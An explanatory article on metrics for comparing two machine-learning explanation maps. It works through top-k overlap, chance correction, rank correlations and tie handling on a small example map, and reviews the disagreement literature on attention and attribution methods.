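# Metrics for comparing two explanation maps: what top-k overlap, rank correlation and their alternatives can and cannot show

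## What an explanation map is and when two of them are compared

An explanation map is a list or grid of numbers, called attribution scores, that show how much each part of a machine-learning model's input mattered to its output. For a model that classifies photographs, the parts are usually pixels, and software displays the map as a heatmap over the picture. For a model that judges loan applications, they are the columns of a table, such as income or past defaults. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, treats all of these maps as vectors with a score for every pixel, table column or graph node. A negative score usually marks a part of the input that counted against the output.

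People want such maps because most of the models are deep neural networks, which have millions of learned parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed one for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores fell on a few pixels that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it, so the researchers inferred that the network concentrates on the boundary.

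Researchers also compare maps with each other and measure how much they differ. Claims that explanations are fragile or robust depend heavily on these measurements.

### How three common methods make a map

Simple gradients are the oldest of the three. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model. If the score for the class "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves almost like one. Its weights there are the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. For a toy model 3a − b with inputs a and b, the gradient map is (3, −1) whatever the values of a and b.

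A gradient describes only a small neighbourhood, and that can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single input x, where the output rises in step with x from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1, and x is the only thing that could have put it there, yet the gradient is 0 because the function is flat at that point. Their alternative, integrated gradients, fixes a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal (for photographs, usually a black image) and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

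score of pixel i = (input value − baseline value) × average gradient for pixel i along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the average.

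Grad-CAM builds its map from a convolutional network's feature maps. These are stacks of progressively coarser grids that the network computes from an image, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the stack at the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid. They average the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, add up the grids using these weights, and set negative totals to zero to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is as coarse as the layer it comes from. For VGG and AlexNet it has 14 by 14, or 196, scores, which interpolation can enlarge to the size of the photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in this form and explains that the coarseness is worth accepting because pixel-level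 gradients tend to be noisy and the late layers carry more information about the class.

### What changes between the two maps

Two explanation maps must have the same number of scores to be compared. The meaning of the comparison depends on what the researcher changed between them.

The two maps may come from different inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images too slightly for a person to notice, required the predicted label to stay the same, and measured how much the map changed. Their experiments popularised top-k overlap and rank correlation for this purpose. Their example is a doctor who uses the map of a malignant tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. A second image, indistinguishable by eye and also labelled malignant, might send the doctor to a different spot. Most of their alterations were adversarial, meaning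 that an algorithm searched for a change to the image that would greatly change the map. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) instead apply ordinary noise and average the change in the map over random draws.

The two maps can come from different models given the same input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working down, and compared each new map with the original. A good method should produce a very different map, because the randomisation destroys what the network had learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a newer type of image classifier. Sengupta and colleagues compare maps from successive checkpoints of one training run, or from retrained copies with nearly the same predictions,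 and want those maps to agree. Dembinsky and colleagues, however, reject the assumption that different models must share an explanation, since two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. This objection probably applies more to retrained copies than to neighbouring checkpoints, whose weights are nearly identical.

A researcher can also keep both the input and the model fixed and run two explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Asked what they count as a disagreement, 21 named a different set of top features, 19 opposite signs and 18 a different order among the top features. Sixteen also looked at the order of features they cared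 about, such as salary and credit score. Hardly anyone went by the raw scores, because 24 considered them not directly comparable between methods. They pointed to LIME, which reports the coefficients of a small linear model, and SHAP, which divides the predicted probability among the features by a rule from game theory.

Two methods can disagree in this way without either having miscalculated. In the flat example above, the simple gradient correctly gives 0 for the effect of a small change at x = 2, and integrated gradients correctly gives 1 for the contribution of x to the whole rise from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues still count the 0 as a defect in an attribution method.

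### What researchers do to the scores first

Researchers usually process raw scores before comparing maps. A pixel in a colour image has three scores, for red, green and blue, and researchers either add these up or, like Simonyan and colleagues, keep the largest in absolute value. Many then take absolute values across the map, so that evidence for and against the class counts alike. Ghorbani and colleagues do this, while Adebayo and colleagues report rank correlations with and without this step. On the retina map, taking absolute values would erase the difference between the edge of a lesion and its interior. Researchers usually then normalise the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores, and Adebayo and colleagues rescale it to the range from −1 to 1. These choices can make the same two raw maps come out more or less similar.

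### Similarity is not faithfulness

A similarity metric takes only two maps as input. It does not measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a particular input. The faithfulness measures they analyse all use the model's outputs. Comprehensiveness, for instance, deletes the features that an explanation picks out as important and records how far the model's score for its prediction falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency keeps only those features, so a small fall is the better result.

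Measures of faithfulness can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues show that for any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity (the error when attribution scores are used to predict the model's response to perturbations), there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. So a researcher cannot rely on one faithfulness measure to settle a puzzling similarity score, because another measure may rank the two maps differently.

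Maps can easily be very similar without being at all faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without any access to the model, and its output looked strikingly like the maps of some well-known methods. That output stays the same even when every weight in the network is randomised. Comparing maps across altered inputs does not rule out this problem either. Sengupta and colleagues score stability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the map of the original input and the maps of its altered versions. A method that returned the same map for every image would have a Δ of 0 and a perfect score of 1. They offer their index as a complement to faithfulness rather than a replacement, which seems right.

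Conversely, a map can change completely over a tiny step in the input and still be correct on both sides. In the function that rises until x = 1 and then goes flat, the gradient is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, and both values match the model's local slope. Ghorbani and colleagues describe deep networks in much the same way, as roughly piecewise linear with many such transitions. A large difference between two maps may therefore come from the explanation method or from the model itself, and the two maps alone are not enough to tell which.

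### The example map and its four altered versions

The metrics are easier to judge on a map small enough to check by hand. The example map is a 5 by 5 grid with a vertical bar in column 2, which scores 9, 8 and 7 in rows 2, 3 and 4. The 22 background pixels hold the values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.22, once each.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
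| Row 2 | 0.16 | **9** | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Row 3 | 0.05 | **8** | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Row 4 | 0.21 | **7** | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Row 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The scores add up to 26.53, and the bar accounts for 24 of that, about 90 per cent. The bar's weakest pixel scores more than thirty times as much as the strongest background pixel. The bar might be a lamp post that a classifier recognises, and the background scores might be faint noise.

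Four altered versions will stand in for the second map in a comparison:

- **Reversed background:** the bar stays as it is, and each background value v becomes 0.23 − v, so that the strongest background pixel becomes the weakest and so on down the line.
- **Near shift:** the bar swaps places with the column 3 values in the same rows (0.12, 0.11 and 0.10), moving one pixel to the right.
- **Far shift:** the bar swaps places with the column 5 values in the same rows (0.15, 0.14 and 0.13), moving three pixels to the right.
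- **Rescaled:** every score doubles.

Row 3 shows what each does:

| Version | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | **8** | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Reversed background | 0.18 | **8** | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Near shift | 0.05 | 0.11 | **8** | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Far shift | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | **8** |
| Rescaled | 0.10 | **16** | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

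The number of altered pixels does not indicate which of these a reader would call a changed explanation. Rescaling alters all 25 scores and reversing the background alters 22, while each shift alters only six.

The far shift is easy to judge because the high scores have moved from the left of the image to its right edge. If they marked a lesion, the biopsy would be taken from the wrong place.

Someone looking at a heatmap would probably not notice the reversed background, since no score moves by more than 0.21 on a scale that runs to 9. But the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically read the top 5 to 10 features, and only three of those are in the bar. The rest would come from the background, and the reversal would replace them with other background features. Whether that counts as a change depends on whether those entries should be read at all.

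The near shift is harder to judge. In a large photograph, a shift of one pixel to the right is invisible, but in a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map one step covers a whole patch of the picture, so the bar may no longer be on the lamp post at all. If the 25 scores belonged to the columns of a table, the near shift would be exactly as serious as the far one, because the order of the columns is arbitrary.

Most people would say that doubling every score in a map changes nothing, and they would be right if the two maps came from different methods, since the units differ anyway. This is less clear if both maps came from the same method. With integrated gradients, doubled scores would mean that the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline had also doubled. With simple gradients, they would mean that the model had become twice as sensitive to every pixel.

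## Top-k overlap: do the most important features stay the same?

Top-k overlap compares only the highest-scoring features of two explanation maps. A researcher picks a number k, takes the k features with the highest scores from each map, and counts how many appear in both sets. If S is the set from one map and T the set from the other,

top-k overlap = |S ∩ T| / k

where |S ∩ T| is the number of features that S and T share. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no feature in common. If some scores are negative, researchers usually rank the features by absolute value.

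Ghorbani and colleagues adopted the metric because often only the most important features help to explain a prediction. They used k = 1000 for ImageNet images and k = 100 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. More recently, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features in pairs of models that perform almost equally well. It treats a low overlap as evidence that the two models base their decisions on different features.

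Some researchers report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one of the sets. If the overlap is o, the sets share o × k features and together contain 2k − o × k, so

J = o / (2 − o)

An overlap of 0.8 is therefore a Jaccard index of 0.67, and an overlap of 0.5 is a Jaccard index of 0.33. The Jaccard index is never higher than the overlap, so comparing one paper's Jaccard index with another's overlap can suggest a difference where there is none. The formula holds only for a single pair of maps. If half the pairs in an experiment have an overlap of 1 and the other half have an overlap of 0, the average overlap and the average Jaccard index are both 0.5, but applying the formula to the average overlap would give a Jaccard index of 0.33.

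### The metric on the example map

With k = 3, the top set of the example map is the bar in column 2. The four altered versions compare with it as follows:

| Version | Three highest-scoring pixels | Top-3 overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | Column 2, rows 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Near shift | Column 3, rows 2 to 4 | 0 |
| Far shift | Column 5, rows 2 to 4 | 0 |
| Rescaled | Column 2, rows 2 to 4 | 1 |

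Reversing the background has no effect because all 22 altered scores lie outside the top three. Doubling the scores has no effect either, since they are used only to choose the top three pixels. Even if the bar's scores fell from 9, 8 and 7 to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, the overlap would still be 1, although the bar's share of the map's total would drop from 90 per cent to 22. Order within the top three makes no difference, so the overlap would also be 1 if the bar scored 7, 8 and 9 from top to bottom.

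Top-k overlap ignores distance, so both shifts score 0. That is reasonable for the columns of a table but harsh for a photograph. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) give examples from a dataset of flower photographs. Adversarial changes to the images reduced the overlap to between 0.04 and 0.45, but the high scores stayed on the flower. They argue that the metric penalises small local shifts too heavily and propose locality-sensitive overlap, which also counts nearby features as matches.

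### How much two unrelated maps overlap

Two unrelated maps will still share some top features by chance. Suppose S is fixed and T consists of k features drawn at random from all n. Each member of T then has a probability of k/n of also being in S. The expected number of shared features is k × k/n, and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/n, which is the chance level.

The whole distribution is hypergeometric, which is the distribution for drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting any back. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derives it by colouring the features in S black and all others white. T is then a handful of k balls, and the probability that exactly r of them are black is

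P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. From the standard formula for the variance of this distribution, the variance of the overlap works out as

(1 − k/n)² / (n − 1)

so the standard deviation is a little under 1/√n when k is a small part of n.

For the example map, with n = 25 and k = 3, the overlap expected by chance is 0.12. Two unrelated sets share no pixels 67 per cent of the time, one pixel 30 per cent of the time, and all three once in 2,300 draws. Both shifts score 0, which is also the most common score for two unrelated maps.

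The table gives the chance level for some common settings. The first four use the image sizes and values of k that Kamath and colleagues list. The last two come from Krishna and colleagues, who compared explanation methods on news sentences (AG News) and tabular data on criminal defendants (COMPAS).

| Setting | Features (n) | k | Chance level | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
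| ImageNet photographs, 227 by 227 | 51,529 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.4 |
| Flower photographs, 128 by 128 | 16,384 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 0.7 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 100 | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| MNIST handwritten digits, 28 by 28 | 784 | 100 | 12.8% | 3.1 |
| AG News, sentence of average length | about 44 | 11 | 25% | 11.4 |
| COMPAS defendants | 7 | 5 | 71.4% | 11.7 |

Two unrelated maps of a traffic sign would have an overlap of about 0.10, but on an ImageNet photograph the same overlap is five times the chance level. On COMPAS the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, because two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three.

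These figures assume that the top pixels of an unrelated map are scattered independently and could be anywhere. In real maps, they tend to cluster. Suppose the second map always has a vertical bar of three pixels, placed at random on the 5 by 5 grid. One of the 15 possible positions matches the original exactly, so a perfect overlap would occur once in 15 draws instead of once in 2,300. The average overlap would also rise slightly, to 0.16, because bars that fit on the grid always cover its middle row. The standard deviations in the table are therefore probably too small for real maps, and if the objects in a dataset are mostly in the centre of the picture, the chance levels are too low as well. A researcher can check this by computing the overlap between maps of different photographs.

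### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva's paper, from 2007, is not about explanation maps. It deals with feature selection, in which an algorithm chooses a few columns of a dataset to train a model on. Algorithms of this kind often pick different columns when they run on different parts of the data, and she wanted to measure how far the selections agree. One of her requirements was that independently drawn sets should get the same value on average, whatever their size. Her index is

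(shared features − expected shared features) / (k − expected shared features)

If we divide everything by k, this becomes a correction for top-k overlap:

corrected overlap = (o − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Identical sets score 1 and unrelated sets score 0 on average. A negative value means the sets share fewer features than expected by chance. The lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when each set contains half the features and the two have none in common. In Kuncheva's example, two runs each select three features out of ten and agree on two of them. The plain overlap is 0.67 and the chance level is 0.3, so the corrected value is 0.52.

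She also computed the Jaccard index for randomly generated selections, and it rose as the sets grew, even though any overlap was due to chance. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of this kind and included correction for chance among five properties that a good measure must have. They criticize Kuncheva's index because it works only when all sets are the same size. This isn't a problem for top-k overlap, because both sets always have k members.

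A published score shows the size of the correction. Kamath and colleagues added one fixed random pattern to every MNIST digit, moving each pixel up or down by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The integrated-gradients maps before and after had an average top-100 overlap of 0.5855. With a chance level of 0.1276, the corrected score is

(0.5855 − 0.1276) / (1 − 0.1276) = 0.52

Even this is more likely too high than too low. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, and most of an MNIST image is black. If a digit's strokes covered 200 pixels and only those pixels had nonzero scores in both maps, the chance level would be 50 per cent. But the random pattern brightens some of the black pixels, which can then have nonzero scores in the second map, so the true chance level is probably somewhere in between.

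Correcting for chance hardly changes the overlap on large photographs. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in ImageNet photographs by 8 (out of 255), the average top-1000 overlap was below 0.30 for all three explanation methods they tested. The correction lowers an overlap of 0.30 only to 0.29.

Text is the opposite case. The highest feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues mention for news sentences is 0.61, between simple gradients and a variant that multiplies them by the input, and correcting for chance reduces it to about 0.48. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced words in a text and measured the overlap in the top half of the words. Using the top half makes the chance level 0.5, so an overlap of 0.6 would be only 0.2 after correction. The four percentages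 in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* have chance levels of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, so overlap would rise from one to the next even if the models' maps were unrelated.

Correcting for chance does not account for how close the top pixels in one map are to those in the other. The flower photograph's overlap of 0.04 is slightly below the chance level of 0.061 for this dataset, even though both maps highlight the flower. The overlap can fall below chance because the attack lowered the scores of the original top pixels.

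### The cliff at place k

Top-k overlap counts the feature ranked k and ignores the one ranked k + 1, though a tiny change in scores can swap them. In the example map, the fourth-highest pixel scores 0.22 and the fifth scores 0.21. With k = 4, if the fifth pixel's score rose by 0.011, less than 0.05% of the map's total, the overlap would fall from 1 to 0.75.

With k = 3, the overlap can miss very large changes in the same map. The weakest pixel of the bar could drop from 7 to 0.23, which would remove a quarter of the map's total, and the overlap would stay at 1. The size of the change it can miss depends on the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1.

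More generally, if no score moves by more than some amount δ, only features whose scores lie within 2δ of the k-th score can enter or leave the top set. A feature more than 2δ above the k-th score will still outrank everything that was outside the set, even if its own score falls by δ and the others rise by δ. The number of features that can enter or leave therefore depends on how many scores are close to the k-th. In a map with 51,529 scores, the 1,000th and the 1,001st are usually almost equal, and hundreds of others may be close to them. Faint noise could then replace a large part of the top set without visibly changing the heatmap.

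Attackers can also exploit the sharp cutoff at place k. The top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues searches for a change to the image that lowers the combined score of the original top k pixels. The overlap falls if some of these pixels drop just below place k, even if they remain important.

Top-k overlap can also miss a large change in a feature's rank if the feature doesn't cross the top-k cutoff. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, changed two words in a patient's description of their symptoms without changing a model's predicted diagnosis. In the explanation, the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh. Top-5 overlap would register this drop, but top-15 overlap would not. Reporting several values of k, as Kamath and colleagues do, at least shows this dependence on k.

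Ties are another problem. Grad-CAM sets all negative totals to zero, and if fewer than k pixels have a positive score, the sorting routine fills the remaining places with zero-scoring pixels, often in storage order. Two maps may then share top pixels that have no importance in either map.

### Agreement on order and sign

The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed also cared about the order and the signs of the top features. The researchers turned this into four metrics, all of which divide by k:

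- **Feature agreement** counts the features that are in both top sets, so it is top-k overlap under another name.
- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same place in both rankings.
- **Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both maps.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same place and the same sign.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models to have explanations that agree with each other, uses the same four.

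The table shows what each adds. A, B and C are the three pixels of the bar, with scores of 9, 8 and 7, and X is a background pixel. The original top three are A, B, C. A minus sign marks a score that has turned negative.

| Top three of the second map | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
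| B, A, −C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A, B, X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X, A, B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Plain overlap is 1 in the first three rows, although the second map has a different order, a different sign or both. The sign can matter a great deal. One of the data scientists described two explanations of the same refused loan, one with a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against. If only one top feature changed sign, sign agreement would fall by just 1/k, which seems too little for such a contradiction. Sign agreement also cannot detect differences in sign once a researcher has taken absolute values.

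The stricter metrics have much lower chance levels. Two unrelated rankings of n features have the same feature in a given place with probability 1/n, so the chance level of rank agreement is 1/n for any k. If signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, requiring a matching sign halves the chance level. For COMPAS, with k = 5 and seven features, the chance levels are 0.71 for feature agreement, 0.36 for sign agreement, 0.14 for rank agreement and 0.07 for signed rank agreement.

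On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that feature agreement was higher than the three stricter metrics, but this would also be true of unrelated maps. Rank agreement was lower on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and they suggest that the larger number of possible rankings may be a reason. The chance levels, 0.05 for the credit dataset and 0.14 for COMPAS, support this. They also found that rank agreement on COMPAS declines as k grows. Chance does not explain this decline, because the chance level is 0.14 for every k. The methods apparently agree more about the first few places than about the later ones.

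They also advise against using top-k metrics on single pixels, which have little meaning on their own, and prefer image segments that correspond to objects. On such segments, LIME and a version of SHAP reached a feature agreement of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92, rank agreement of 0.85 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. A photograph usually has only a few such segments, so chance may account for a good part of these high values.

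### Distances between top-k lists

Rank agreement is also crude. In the last row of the table, a new feature takes first place and pushes A and B down by one. Rank agreement drops to 0, although A is still directly ahead of B. It also gives the same score of 0.33 to the orders B, A, C, where two neighbours have swapped, and C, B, A, where the whole order is reversed.

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar dealt with such cases in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003) by adapting two older distances between rankings to lists that do not have the same members. One of them, the footrule, adds up how many places each feature has moved. A feature that is missing from a list has no place there, and a natural choice is to treat it as if it were in place k + 1. For k = 3 the largest possible total is 12, when the lists have nothing in common. Dividing by 12 gives these distances from A, B, C:

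| Second list | Total places moved | Footrule distance | Plain overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.17 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| A, B, X | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| X, A, B | 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Plain overlap is the same whether X enters the top k in last place or first place, but the footrule distance is three times as large when X enters in first place.

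The other distance counts the pairs of features that the two lists put in opposite orders, treating any listed feature as ranked above an unlisted one. For A, B, X there is one such pair, because the first list puts C above X and the second puts X above C. For X, A, B there are three, because X now also ranks above A and B. When two features are both in one list and both missing from the other, it is impossible to tell whether their order differs. Fagin and colleagues give each such pair an adjustable penalty, which can be zero.

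Another option is to combine overlaps at several values of k into a distance. For X, A, B the overlap with the original is 0 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.67 at k = 3, an average of 0.39. For A, B, X the average is 0.89. Kamath and colleagues use a weighted sum over all values of k, with weights that shrink as k grows, and show that it meets the mathematical requirements for a distance. This reduces the effect of the sharp cutoff, because the result doesn't depend on a single k.

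Burger and colleagues want a comparison of ranked explanations to meet three requirements. It should handle lists with different members, which are unavoidable when an attack replaces words. It should give more weight to a move from place 1 to place 10 than to a move from 10 to 20. It should also take the sizes of the scores into account. The footrule meets only the first requirement. For lists of 20 or more features, it counts the move from 1 to 10 as nine places and the move from 10 to 20 as ten. Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap, which gives the top of the list more weight.

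For images, none of these refinements accounts for how far apart the important features are in the two maps. The near shift and the far shift both score 0 on all four agreement metrics and have the maximum footrule distance of 1, because a feature's rank contains no information about its position in the image.

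## Rank correlation: does the order of all features stay the same?

To compute a rank correlation, a researcher ranks all the features in each map by score and measures how well the two rankings agree, so there is no cutoff to choose. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) calls Kendall's tau the most common index for evaluating whether explanation maps withstand attacks. Ghorbani et al. and Adebayo et al. used Spearman's rho. Both measures are 1 when the order is the same, −1 when it is exactly reversed, and 0 on average for unrelated maps.

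Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. If no two scores within a map are equal, it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features, d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, and Σ means the sum over all features.

Kendall's tau looks at features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both maps rank the same feature higher and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

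tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so it falls more than tau when a few features move far and less when many features move slightly. In a ranking of 25 features, swapping 12 pairs of neighbours lowers rho to 0.99 and tau to 0.92. If the last feature jumps to first place and the others each move down one, rho is 0.77 and tau is 0.84. For this reason, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses tau for the stability of individual explanations and rho for overall trends.

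### The metrics on the example map

| Version | Σd² | Discordant pairs (of 300) | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed background | 3,542 | 231 | −0.36 | −0.54 |
| Near shift | 1,014 | 69 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Far shift | 600 | 51 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is almost the opposite of top-3 overlap, which was 1 for the reversed background and 0 for both shifts. The bar has only three pixels, so 231 of the 300 pairs consist of two background pixels, and reversing the background reverses the order of every such pair. The score is therefore clearly negative, even though nobody would notice the change on a heatmap.

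The far shift scores higher than the near shift, although the bar moves three times as far, because rho does not depend on distance. The column 5 pixels that swap with the bar happen to have slightly higher background scores (0.13 to 0.15) than those in column 3 (0.10 to 0.12), so the swapped pixels move fewer places in the ranking. Rho would have been 0.98 if the bar had swapped with the three strongest background pixels and −0.12 if it had swapped with the three weakest, wherever those pixels were.

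The unimportant features have even more influence in large maps. Suppose the top features, a share f of the total, keep their exact ranks while all the others are in random order. In a large map, tau then averages 1 − (1 − f)² and rho averages 1 − (1 − f)³. For the top 1,000 of 51,529 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, this gives a tau of 0.04 and a rho of 0.06. So rank correlation can be close to zero even when the 1,000 most important pixels keep their exact ranks. Conversely, if the top 1,000 pixels swapped places with the next 1,000, rho would be 0.9999 even though top-1000 overlap would be 0.

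Wang and Kong's results on CIFAR-10 probably show this influence in practice. They attacked integrated-gradients maps of a normally trained model and found an average top-k overlap of 0.47 and a tau of 0.17. When they averaged each map over many copies of the image with slight random noise, the overlap rose only to 0.53, but tau more than doubled, to 0.38. Most of the improvement was presumably in the order of pixels outside the top k.

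### Ties

Maps made with Grad-CAM, or with integrated gradients and a black baseline, often contain many exact zeros. Features with equal scores have no order, so a researcher has to decide what to do with them.

For rho, the usual solution is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and then compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The shortcut formula with Σd² no longer works. For Kendall's tau, the usual solution is a variant called tau-b:

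tau-b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

Here P is the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second map. A pair that is tied in either map counts as neither concordant nor discordant. Ties also shrink the denominator, so a map compared with itself still scores 1. If every score in a map is the same, neither rho nor tau-b is defined.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose every background pixel in the example map is exactly 0 and the bar moves one pixel to the right. Only nine pairs have a definite order in both maps, namely those with one pixel from the old bar and one from the new, and all nine are discordant. The near shift then scores as follows:

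| Treatment of ties | Score |
|---|---|
| tau-b | −0.13 |
| Plain tau, dividing by all 300 pairs | −0.03 |
| Plain tau, with tied pixels ranked upwards in reading order | 0.50 |
| rho with average ranks | −0.14 |
| Shortcut formula for rho with average ranks | 0.64 |

The 0.50 comes from a sorting routine that puts the zeros in the same arbitrary order in both maps, which the metric counts as agreement. The 0.64 is wrong because the shortcut assumes that all ranks are different.

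Mikriukov and colleagues print the shortcut formula but computed their results with SciPy, a library that by default averages tied ranks for rho and uses tau-b for tau. They needed a method that handles ties because they limited LIME to the top 10 features, and one of their datasets has 16. If the other six count as zero, they are all tied.

### The dispute over text explanations

Language model researchers disagreed about the influence of unimportant features on rank correlation. Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines the model's internal representations of the words in proportion to these weights. Researchers often displayed the weights as an explanation map.

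Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should correlate with other measures of importance. They compared it with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and the tasks included classifying reviews and answering questions. For this model, the mean tau for each dataset ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out scores. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the mean tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

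They acknowledged that noise from many irrelevant words could artificially lower tau. But they argued that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally considerably higher. The higher values for the simpler model were also evidence against noise as the only cause.

This answer is good but not conclusive, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may well put even the unimportant words in a similar order. Attention could agree with both on the important words and still have a low tau because it orders the rest differently. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that there may be strong agreement among the top words only, but they did not test for it because they saw no obvious way to choose k or to correlate two top sets with different members.

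Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether established explanation methods would pass the same test. They applied LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input) and two versions of SHAP to 500 texts from each of five datasets. One model was a recurrent network like Jain and Wallace's. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, which is the type of network behind current language models. Leaving out pairs in which one method is built on the other, the mean values of tau were:

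| | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Established methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with established methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the established methods slightly better than those methods agreed with each other. A low correlation with them is therefore weak evidence against attention.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same researchers asked the field to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. In one of their examples, the different heatmaps for a film review highlight roughly the same words, yet the average tau is 0.01. They also question whether a single ideal ranking exists. When two words together reveal a contradiction, for instance, it is unclear which should rank higher. In their view, unless the correct ranking is known, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They still consider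 it useful for checking whether methods are interchangeable. Two versions of SHAP that approximate the same quantity had a mean tau of 0.28, so a researcher cannot simply substitute one for the other.

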